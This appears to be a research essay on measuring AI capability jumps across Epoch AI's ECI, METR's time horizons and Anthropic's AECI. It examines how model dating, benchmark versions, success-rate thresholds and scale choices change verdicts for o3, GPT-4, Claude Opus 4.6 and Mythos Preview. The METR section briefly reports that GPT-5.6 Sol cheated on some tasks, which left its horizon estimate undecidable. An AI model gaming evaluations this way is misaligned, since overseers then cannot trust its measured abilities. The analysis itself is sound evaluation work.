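A more basic objection is that the speed-up may come from how capability is measured. *General capability*, an essay on the problems of putting capability on an axis, argues that the choice of benchmarks is not independent of the models they measure. A shared flaw could then produce the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and METR's time horizon, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the acceleration is real. The essay also likens the ECI to an IQ scale, whose intervals depend on the assumptions used to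 build it. If those assumptions stretch the top of the scale, steady progress will look like acceleration.

This objection has some merit, because the metrics overlap. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, feeds both the ECI and the maths index. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* also lists WeirdML as part of the ECI, and WeirdML shows no break on its own. Results on three metrics are better evidence than a result on one, but the three are not independent. A stretched scale explains the jump less convincingly, since it would tend to bend a trend gradually and would not separate reasoning models from others released in the same months.

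### What goes on the episode list

2024 hardly counts as a jump under AI Impacts' formula. The table compares o1-mini, the higher-scoring of the two September models, with three earlier trends.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Gain over the previous record | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from December 2021 to April 2024, original data | 8.3 | 4.1 points | 0.2 years |
| Non-reasoning models to February 2025, 2026 data | 6.4 | 6.6 points | 0.8 years |
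| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2026 data | 3.0 | 6.6 points | 2.0 years |

The last figure is 1.98 years before rounding, so o1-mini falls just short of a two-year threshold even on the slowest earlier trend. Across the error bar on o1-mini's score, from 133.0 to 138.0, the middle figure ranges from about three months to a year.

A rule based on the slope ratio gives a different answer. If the ratio must be at least 1.5, the ECI qualifies whether the trend bends in April (1.85) or splits in September (about 1.6 in the original data and 2.2 in the 2026 data). METR's series, at 1.4, doesn't. If the ratio must be at least 2, the ECI qualifies only with the September split in the 2026 data.

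An analyst could therefore list 2024 as a small level jump, as the start of a faster trend, or not at all. The faster trend seems best supported, because it appears under both ways of fitting the ECI, while the jump appears only if the trend lines before and after the change don't have to meet. The speed-up should count as one episode, even though each new record will look like another jump if later models are still compared with the old trend.

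The new trend then becomes the baseline for judging later models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, above the trend for reasoning models that came before OpenAI's Astra models. Extending the September 2026 line to November gives about 168, with a 90 percent prediction range that reaches roughly 174. The model is therefore about five months ahead of the line and at the upper edge of the range. One score isn't enough to show whether the slope has changed again.

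The date matters as much as the category. A warning indicator that moved in June 2024 would be two months late if the episode began with the April bend, three months early if it began with the first reasoning models in September, and four months early if it began with METR's break in October. April is the weakest starting point because it depends on a formula that rules out a jump and on at least one score with a doubtful date. September has the advantage of marking an actual release, although OpenAI must have had the models for some time before then.

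## OpenAI's o3: announcement date or release date

OpenAI published the first results for o3, the successor to its reasoning model o1, on 20 December 2024. Researchers could volunteer from that day to help with safety testing, according to Willison, a programmer who took notes during the announcement broadcast. The public release came 117 days (3.8 months) later, on 16 April 2025. OpenAI gave o3 to developers and most paying ChatGPT users immediately and to large business and university customers a week later, while free users got only the smaller o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025).

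### The December model and the April model

The announcement date and the release date belong to two different models. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested o3 on 100 private puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 solved 75.7 percent when it made six attempts at each puzzle, at a cost of roughly $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 87.5 percent, but used about 172 times as much computing power and cost roughly $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize said it could pay a person about $5 to solve one.

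ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives much lower scores for the released o3.

| Test | December 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, cheaper setting | 75.7% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-1, more expensive setting | 87.5% | 53% |
| FrontierMath | just over 25% | about 10% |

The settings in the two columns don't match exactly. The released model also has a "high" setting, but at that setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82 percent of those right. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because so few answers came back. It also found that earlier answers were more often correct, so 82 percent is probably too high an estimate for all 100 puzzles.

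OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, with less computing power for each answer and extra training for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the December version on 75 percent of ARC-AGI's public practice puzzles. Nobody has published a result for that version without this training, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the fall in scores.

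The FrontierMath gap is weaker evidence that the model itself got worse. OpenAI ran the December test, when models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored under 2 percent (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI, which built the benchmark with OpenAI's funding, ran the April test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the difference: OpenAI may have used better supporting software, used more computing power, or scored a different set of problems (180 against Epoch AI's 290).

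Whether o3 counts as an episode can depend on which version is used. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that o3 came third in Epoch AI's April results, behind o4-mini and o3-mini. OpenAI had released o3-mini in January, so the release of o3 set no record on this test. The December score, however, was more than ten times the scores that Fortune gives for earlier models.

An episode list should therefore treat the two versions as separate systems, each with its own date and scores. Outsiders can't fill in the missing December scores because OpenAI never released that version to the public. OpenAI has since removed even the released o3 from ChatGPT.

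### What a shifted date does to a jump

AI Impacts' formula can be written as J = G / r − (t1 − t0), where J is the jump, G is the gain over the previous record, r is the rate of progress, and t0 and t1 are the dates of the previous and new records. If an analyst moves t1 earlier by d, G and r stay the same and the elapsed time shrinks by d, so the jump grows by d. The elapsed time before the next record grows by d, so that record's jump shrinks by d and the total of the two jumps stays the same.

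If the analyst also moves the previous record's date by d0, the jump changes by d − d0, so moving every model's date by the same amount does not change the jump. Models that their developers held back for an unusually long or short time distort it, as do lists that use the announcement date for one model and the release date for another.

When a jump equals decades of earlier progress, a few months' difference in its date hardly matters. ARC Prize noted that scores on its puzzles took four years to rise from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024. At that rate of 1.25 points a year, a score of 75.7 percent is a jump of 56.0 years if dated to the December announcement and 55.6 years if dated to the April release. Using the released model's 53 percent instead cuts the jump to about 37 years, so the choice of version matters far more here than the choice of date.

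These estimates of the jump's size are not credible. They come from a trend near the floor of a percentage scale, and they leave out o1, which had already scored much higher than GPT-4o. ARC Prize also reports that a large ensemble of low-compute programs from its public competition had reached 81 percent on a similar set of puzzles. But these estimates do show that the four months between announcement and release make little difference when the jump is measured in decades.

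### o3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index

On the ECI, the four months between o3's announcement and its release can equal most of the jump from o1, measured in months of progress. In the data behind the original analysis of the 2024 speed-up, Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.28, dated 17 December 2024, and o3 at 146.76, dated 16 April 2025. The gain of 4.48 points equals 6.7 months of progress at 8 points a year, roughly the rate before the speed-up, or 3.6 months at 15 points a year, roughly the rate after it.

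The table shows the jumps after subtracting the time between the two models, dated in three ways. OpenAI had already published results for o1 on 12 September 2024, the day it released o1-preview, so o1 also has an earlier date. Jumps are in months, and the brackets show how far each moves across the error bar on o3's score, 143.86 to 148.87.

| Dates used | Jump at 8 points a year | Jump at 15 points a year |
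|---|---|---|
| Release for both models | 2.8 (−1.6 to 5.9) | −0.4 (−2.7 to 1.3) |
| Release for o1, announcement for o3 | 6.6 (2.3 to 9.8) | 3.5 (1.2 to 5.2) |
| Announcement for both models | 3.5 (−0.9 to 6.6) | 0.3 (−2.0 to 2.0) |

Using o3's announcement date instead of its release date adds 3.8 months in both columns. Using announcement dates for both models adds 0.7 months, because OpenAI also took about three months to release o1. Much of the apparent leap in December therefore comes from comparing o3's announcement with o1's release. If a list required a jump of at least six months, o3 would qualify only with these mixed dates and the slower rate.

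The brackets understate the uncertainty because o1's score also has an error bar, from 139.85 to 143.76. If the two scores are wrong in opposite directions, the 6.6-month figure could be anywhere from about zero to more than 13 months.

Dating o3 from December instead of April adds months to its jump and takes the same number from the next one. OpenAI's next record, o3-pro, scored 148.75 on 10 June 2025. On a trend of 8 points a year, it was 1.2 months ahead if o3 dates from April and 2.7 months behind if o3 dates from December.

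The table compares o3 with OpenAI's own previous best. In the whole field, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.03 a week before o3 came out. By release date, Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore the previous record, and o3's jump is 3.9 months at the slow rate and 2.0 at the fast one. By announcement date, o3 comes first with a higher score, so Gemini 2.5 Pro never sets a record. Shifting a model's date adds exactly the length of the shift to its jump only if the shift doesn't move the model past another record.

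Epoch AI's September 2026 trend line for reasoning models shows a similar contrast. If o3 is dated by its release, its score is about one month ahead of the line and well inside the 90 percent prediction range. If it is dated by its announcement on 20 December, the score is about five months ahead and above the top of the range. The line uses o3's release date, which slightly favours the first result.

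All the December figures assume that the announced model would have had the released model's score. The formula behind the ECI gives a rough idea of how much this assumption could matter. With a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21 for ARC-AGI, the released model's 53 percent corresponds to a capability of about 146, close to its actual ECI. The December score of 75.7 percent corresponds to about 151. That would put the announced o3 more than a year ahead of trend if the trend is 8 points a year, and nearly seven months ahead if it is 15. These figures are probably too high, because a single benchmark is a poor basis for an ECI, especially when the developer has trained on its practice puzzles. The true jump in December could still have been larger than the table shows.

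### One wrong entry in a database

Recording the wrong date has the same effect as choosing a different one. Epoch AI's earlier data contain a doubtful entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, corrected in the later data, that probably gave a September score a May 2024 date. The September version came out on September 24, twelve days after o1-preview.

The wrong entry made Gemini 1.5 Pro the record holder that o1-preview had to beat. Without that entry, the previous record holder is Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table converts jumps to months at 8 points a year, using the earlier scores throughout and changing only the Gemini entry.

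| Model | With the May entry for Gemini | With the entry corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.6 | no record |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no record | 1.3 |
| o1-preview | 0.7 | 5.1 |

Correcting one row moves o1-preview from about three weeks ahead of trend to five months ahead, or 5.9 months if the later table's scores are also used. Before rounding, both columns add up to the same total. The May entry had just credited most of the progress to a Google model that never led the index when dated correctly. o1-mini scored about a point higher than o1-preview, which would add one to two months to each result.

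The two tables also differ on other dates. The later table moves Gemini 1.0 Pro from February 2024 to December 2023 and Falcon-40B from March to May 2023. It also gives a January 2024 release date for a version of GPT-4 Turbo labeled November 2023. None of these models was at the frontier, so the differences don't affect any jumps. When time is short, it makes sense to check the record holders' dates first.

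### How Epoch AI and METR date models

Epoch AI's database of AI models has one date column, which may hold the publication, announcement or release date. If the day is unknown, Epoch AI enters the 15th of the month, and if the month is unknown too, it enters 1 July. The 1 July default could make a date wrong by up to six months, which is longer than the gap between o3's announcement and release.

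Three of the six records before April 2024 in Epoch AI's original analysis belong to models it marks as unreleased: DeepMind's Gopher, Google's GLaM, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia. The early part of the trend therefore mixes announcement dates with release dates, while the later part uses only release dates. The mixture has little effect on the slope here. A line from Gopher to Claude 3 Opus rises by 10.1 points a year, compared with 10.5 for a line that starts from InstructGPT, the first model in the data that outsiders could use.

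METR dates models by their public release. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR sometimes tests models before release but publishes a result only once the model is public, so a model that is never released would not appear on its list. METR also warns that the list may omit some of the most capable models, because METR lacks the capacity to test them all. Under the formula, omitting a record-setting model merges its jump with the next one. If two successive models were each three months ahead of trend and METR skipped the first, the second would appear to be six months ahead.

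Even with a rule based on release dates, people can disagree about which version counts. *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page with a copy of METR's data, dates GPT-2 to February 2019, when OpenAI announced it. Epoch AI's copy dates it to November 2019, when the largest version came out. For GPT-3.5, *AI Doubling Rate* uses March 2022, when the first GPT-3.5 model came out, and Epoch AI uses September 2023, when the version METR tested, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, came out.

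GPT-4 looks much more like a burst of progress if GPT-3.5 is dated to 2022 rather than 2023, even though the scores are the same. With the 2022 date, the time horizon rose about ninefold in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With the 2023 date, GPT-3.5 comes after GPT-4 and sets no record, so GPT-4 has to be compared with GPT-3 from May 2020. On that comparison, the time horizon rose about 36-fold in 2.8 years, or 3.6-fold a year.

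### GPT-4's seven hidden months

OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. It released the model on 14 March 2023, about seven months later, after further tuning and safety testing. That gap is nearly twice the one between o3's announcement and release, and people outside the company had little way of knowing about GPT-4 in the meantime.

On the ECI, GPT-4 scored 7.2 points more than GPT-3.5, which is 10.8 months of progress at 8 points a year. GPT-3.5 was released in March 2022, so GPT-4 was about a month behind trend when it came out. Dating GPT-4 to August 2022 instead puts it nearly six months ahead. Neither figure deserves much weight, because GPT-4's error bar spans 18 points and its score in August 2022 may have been different.

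Dating GPT-4 to the end of its training also lengthens the lull that followed, which makes any speed-up in 2024 look sharper. The next record, Claude 3 Opus, came almost a year after GPT-4's release but 18 months after the end of its training. The 18-month gap is an unfair comparison, though, because it dates Claude 3 Opus by its release, and that model must also have existed for some time before then.

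### Matching the date to the indicator

A warning indicator that moved on 1 February 2025 would have moved 74 days before o3's release but 43 days after its announcement. If the indicator is a survey of forecasters, using the release date would credit it with a warning when the forecasters may only have been reacting to the announcement. The announcement date is the right one for anything that responds to public news, such as forecasts or share prices, because the news was public from then on. AI Impacts' practice of using the latest possible date would be a mistake here.

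Release dates suit indicators meant to warn about effects on the public, such as misuse or changes in employment, since few people could use o3 before April. If access is staggered, the date should be when the relevant group got the model.

Indicators based on a developer's inputs, such as spending on chips or the pace of internal research, need an even earlier date. OpenAI said in its release post that it used about ten times as much computing power to train o3 as to train o1. A rise in computing power detected in January 2025 would have preceded the release, but OpenAI already had a model good enough for the December results. The best date for such an indicator is the end of training or the first internal use. Companies seldom publish either, although Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview. When neither is available, the announcement gives the latest possible date, because the model must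 have existed by then.

An indicator built from published test results has its own delay. METR published o3's time horizon on the day the model was released, but took 11 weeks to add Gemini 3 Pro and six months to add DeepSeek-V3. If an analyst enters those scores under the models' release dates, the indicator will include information that nobody had at the time. The indicator should use the date on which METR published each score, even if the episode it is tested against is dated by release.

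## METR's time horizon: how the scale and the success rate change the verdict

Dating o3 by its announcement instead of its release changed its jump by about four months. On METR's time horizon, changing the success rate or the set of tasks can matter as much, even with the same models and dates.

### How METR estimates a horizon

METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark automatically. It pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and typically collects about four attempts per task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's human time, so times of 30 and 120 minutes give 60 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that METR had no usable times for 29 percent of the tasks and relied on a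 time supplied by an expert.

An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β · log(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.7, a system would succeed on 81 percent of 15-minute tasks and 27 percent of eight-hour tasks.

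METR does not count how long the system takes, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works alone for two hours. It also does not mean that the system has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

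### The same models at 50 and 80 percent

The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. A March 2026 note by METR has the formula for 80 percent:

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon when β is 1, and a sixteenth when β is 0.5. The table shows METR's estimates at both success rates for four models on version 1.1 of its task suite.

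| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 37 seconds | 18% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 34 seconds | 16% |
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 4 minutes | 29 seconds | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 14.5 hours | 63 minutes | 7% |

In the year after GPT-4, the 50 percent horizon rose slightly while the 80 percent horizon fell by about a fifth. The contrast is sharper in the original version of the suite, where the 50 percent horizon rose from 5.4 to 8.5 minutes between the two versions of GPT-4 while the 80 percent horizon stayed at about a minute.

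The two success rates also give different pictures of later models. A commenter under *METR Time Horizons*, a post arguing that horizons now grow tenfold a year, described the 80 percent series as stagnating after GPT-4, then improving rapidly, then returning to the earlier slope after o3. The post's author saw no such clear slowdown at 50 percent. GPT-5 fits the commenter's description. By the figures in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, its horizon was about one and a half times o3's at 50 percent, but only one and a quarter times at 80 percent. Another commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50 percent result drew attention, lies on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 at 80 percent. Opus 4.6 would therefore be a candidate for an episode list built at 50 percent, but not for one built at 80 percent.

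The 80 percent horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50 percent horizon, though, so it isn't independent evidence. METR explains that the curve has too few parameters to fit its two ends separately, so improving on very hard tasks can lower the 80 percent horizon. Suppose a new model doubles the 50 percent horizon from four hours to eight, and its extra successes on long tasks flatten the curve from a β of 0.7 to 0.5. Its 80 percent horizon falls from 33 minutes to 30, even if it does no worse on short tasks. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), goes further, arguing that the published 80 percent horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

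A time horizon can also be defined without fixing a success rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the longest task length at which a model is still more reliable than the people METR timed. This measure doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50 percent horizon over the same period. A model that doubled the previous record after three months would be almost four months ahead of the 50 percent trend but a month behind the faster one.

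### What version 1.1 did to old results

In January 2026, METR replaced its original suite with version 1.1, which has more tasks and runs on different testing software. METR published horizon estimates, in minutes, for both versions.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
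| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Most of the changes in the estimates between versions 1.0 and 1.1 come from the tasks and from random variation between runs, and METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The estimates for GPT-4 fell and most estimates for recent models rose, which steepened the trend. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 set a clear record in version 1.0 but barely beats its predecessor in version 1.1.

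Both versions give a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019. At that rate, AI Impacts' formula puts GPT-5 almost exactly on trend relative to o3 in version 1.0, but 1.6 months ahead in version 1.1. At the 89-day rate since 2024, GPT-5 is more than a month behind trend in version 1.1.

METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, none from before 2023, so its long-run trend joins old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to new ones for everything later. The rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is ninefold in version 1.0 but sixfold in the joined series, because only GPT-4's estimate changed. An analyst who needs GPT-4 as an episode would do better to take both models' estimates from version 1.0.

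The change of version also affects the argument over recent progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, written in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days that year, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He saw somewhat faster progress without any very large jumps. A few months later, with version 1.1, *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time since 2024 at about 3.5 months, twice the historical pace.

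### Human time is an uneven measure of difficulty

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI models by replacing the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, shared by all the models. The flexible curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did on all 12 of their measures, mostly by improving predictions for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

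The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A 20-minute task is barely harder for these models than a 3-minute one. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains, or 3.3 doublings.

This can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose AI ability rises by two units a year, and task difficulty rises by one unit with every doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where each doubling adds only a fifth of a unit. The horizon then takes four months to go from 3 minutes to 30 and another 20 months to reach 5 hours. At the earlier trend of two doublings a year, the first stretch would have taken 20 months, so it looks like a jump of 16 months.

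METR's published figures largely avoid this problem, by accident. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities nearly coincide with METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons do. METR fits a straight line through the whole suite, which ignores the flat stretch, so its horizons behave like ability scores labelled in minutes. Doublings of the published horizon are therefore a reasonable measure of a jump, but the values in minutes are doubtful for GPT-4-era models.

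### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for failed human attempts, times based on very few attempts, and tasks that nobody completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

The horizons themselves moved much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the ratios between them unchanged, so it doesn't affect jumps measured in doublings. Even if one model's horizon rose by 28 percent and the next model's by 47 percent, the gain between them would change by only 0.2 doublings, or less than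 a month at the 131-day doubling time.

Threshold crossings don't have this protection. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so the date on which a model first reached, say, an eight-hour horizon could be five months too early or too late. An episode list that includes the first model to reach that horizon has to allow for this margin.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, the human times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the doubling time would be wrong. METR would have to release more data for anyone to check.

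### Where the suite runs out of tasks

A 50 percent horizon is easy to locate when a model succeeds on most short tasks and fails on most long ones. When it succeeds on almost everything, there are few failures from which to estimate where its success rate falls to 50 percent. *How to game the METR plot* had already raised this problem with the first version, in which only 14 tasks had human times between one and four hours, the range where the frontier moved in 2025. In version 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

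The estimates for the strongest models are therefore sensitive to small choices. In March 2026, METR corrected a fitting mistake, a penalty that had made every curve slightly too shallow. METR says the correction cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 14.5 hours to about 12, which equals more than a month of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

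In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, two and a half months after Opus 4.5 had reached about five. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, the central estimate puts Opus 4.6 about three months ahead of trend, but the interval extends from two months behind to more than thirteen months ahead.

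METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR now labels all measurements above that length unreliable. Sixteen hours is a third longer than Opus 4.6's horizon two months earlier, almost exactly on trend. At 55 hours, Mythos Preview would be seven months ahead of trend, and at 8.5 it would not be a record. This estimate can't show whether Mythos Preview was a jump, and an analyst who treats 16 hours as an exact score rather than a minimum would conclude without good grounds that it wasn't.

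The verdict also depends on how cheating is scored. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks, and in June 2026 METR gave three estimates of its time horizon, none of which it considers robust. By Metavert's account, the horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success. At 11 hours the model sets no record, but at 71 it is more than two doublings beyond Mythos Preview's 16 hours.

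METR responded in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one new task, models designed tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to grade. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another new task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

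Such grades avoid the ceiling, but they are hard to use for identifying a jump. Two grades given a year apart show that models improved, but nobody knows how many months of progress separate "clearly below" from "borderline above". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Whether capability has a unit at all

The same difficulty may apply to every measure of capability, even those that give precise numbers. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis asks what would justify saying that one advance was twice as large as another. Each degree on a temperature scale represents the same amount of heating. But if one person gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, we wouldn't say the first is 50 percent better at maths. The scores show who is probably better, but not by how much.

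Lewis argues that time horizons and the ECI have the same defect. METR's horizon grows roughly exponentially with a model's total score on the task suite, so steady gains in score produce increasingly large gains in hours. If hours were the right unit of capability, the seven-hour gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all the progress made before Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, that gain is a little over one, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

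The choice of scale also changes the size of a jump in months. Before METR's March correction, the horizons of GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were 214, 320 and 870 minutes. Extending a straight line through the first two puts Opus 4.6 about 16 months ahead of trend if the line is drawn in minutes, and about six months ahead if it is drawn in doublings. Both results are in months of earlier progress, so they share a unit, but the analyst still has to decide on which scale that progress was steady.

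The ECI's scale depends on the assumption that scores on every benchmark rise along the same S-shaped curve, apart from a shift and a stretch. Without that assumption, the ECI can only rank the models. Growth in both the ECI and the time horizon sped up in 2024, but Lewis thinks a shared measurement flaw may be the cause.

Part of the reply is that the trend doesn't depend on one choice of curve. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* argued that many curves fit success against task length reasonably well, and that the exponential trend appears with different ones. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of maths and programming puzzles, used a different formula and found similar rankings and horizons, though it treats a horizon as a summary of one benchmark, not a constant of the model. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though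 the absolute horizons differed. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty well across METR's suite as a whole, so the scale has some basis outside the tests.

A critic on the news site Transformer answered that the other fields' benchmarks share METR's weaknesses. Many of their human times are guesses, their tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train their models for all of these benchmarks. This seems a fair objection to relying on the agreement between series. Changing the curve can't remove an error caused by the choice of tasks, and OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real work assigned by employees than on METR's original suite.

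Lewis's argument is strongest against claims about size. It weakens claims about the order of models much less, and that order is enough to establish who held a record and when. Moss's analysis suggests a similar limit in METR's own results, since four different trend shapes fit them about equally well but give very different forecasts. The best check on the 2024 speed-up would be a long series of open-ended work that people grade by hand, but METR's new tasks have too little history to provide one yet.

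## Claude Mythos Preview: one developer's trend or the whole field's

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, who use it to find and fix security flaws in important software. METR's task suite had too few long tasks to show whether the model was a jump. Using its own version of the ECI, Anthropic found that its models had begun to improve faster. It compared them only with its own earlier models, so the result doesn't show whether the whole field sped up.

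### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, introduces the Anthropic ECI (AECI). Like the ECI, it uses item response theory to place models on one scale. It covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Only a few models and tests link the public results to the internal ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores.

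To look for a speed-up, Anthropic keeps only the models that set a new company record, each at its best-scoring setting. It then chooses one of these models as the breakpoint, fits a line to the records on each side and calculates the ratio of the two slopes.

Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got slope ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The lowest comes from the break at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). *Over eight months of progress in two* gives the slopes for that break as 15.5 points a year before it and 28.8 after.

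A later breakpoint leaves fewer models after the break, which makes the ratio less stable. Figures Anthropic published later allow a rough reconstruction for a break at Claude Opus 4.6, the model just before Mythos Preview. The line through Anthropic's records up to Opus 4.6 rises by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview lies 5.8 points above it. If Opus 4.6 was exactly on the line, Mythos Preview gained 8.1 points in two months, or 48 points a year, which is 3.6 times the earlier rate. If Mythos Preview's true score was three points lower, the ratio falls to 2.2, and if it was three points higher, the ratio rises to 4.9.

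An error of three points in Mythos Preview's score is quite possible. Anthropic says the error bars are quite large because most of its benchmarks are too easy for the model. METR's suite has the same problem.

All three ratios pass a threshold of 1.5, but the lowest fails a threshold of 2. The choice of breakpoint also determines the episode's date. An indicator that moved in January 2026 would be three months early if the episode is dated to the announcement of Mythos Preview, and about two months late if it is dated to the break at Opus 4.5.

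### Would every new model have looked like a break?

Anthropic also ran what it calls a walk-forward analysis. It refitted the whole index as of each past release date, using only the data available at that time, to see whether each new model had looked like a break in the trend when it appeared or whether Mythos Preview was unusual.

These refits are close to what a retrospective test needs, because someone judging a model in 2025 had only the scores available then. But Anthropic did not publish figures from them, so outsiders can't count how many earlier models would have raised a false alarm. That number matters because a similar procedure by Ho and colleagues found an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that had none.

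Anthropic also removed groups of benchmarks and models to see how much the ratio changed. It calls the result relatively stable at one point, but concludes elsewhere that the size of the bend varies significantly with the data and method. It considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty.

The cause of the bend affects which indicators could have predicted it. Anthropic interviewed the staff responsible for the gains and concluded that human researchers had made the advances without much help from AI. It could not publish the evidence because the details of the advance are sensitive. If Anthropic is right, the candidate indicator that RAND's study identified, how much AI speeds up AI research, would have shown little before the bend.

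### The jump in months, and the model that followed

If the previous record was on the trend line, Mythos Preview's jump equals 5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years of progress, or about five months. At 15.5 points a year, the rate before the break at Opus 4.5, it equals four and a half months. Both figures are within the four to seven months implied by *Over eight months of progress in two* and far below a two-year threshold.

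Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was back near the earlier trend line. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's figures, which put Opus 4.7 about 1.0 point above the line. That is less than a month of progress and within the trend's error bars.

Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope ratio, because Mythos Preview had already scored higher. Anthropic's best model was five months ahead of trend, while the best Claude model the public could buy was roughly on trend. A list of episodes would therefore include an event in the spring of 2026 if it tracked what Anthropic can build, but not if it tracked what the public can use.

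The commenter took Opus 4.7 as a sign that Mythos Preview had not sped up Anthropic's research enough to improve the Opus models. That seems premature, because a new model takes time to train and researchers need time to learn to use a better assistant. Any effect of Mythos Preview would probably show up in later models.

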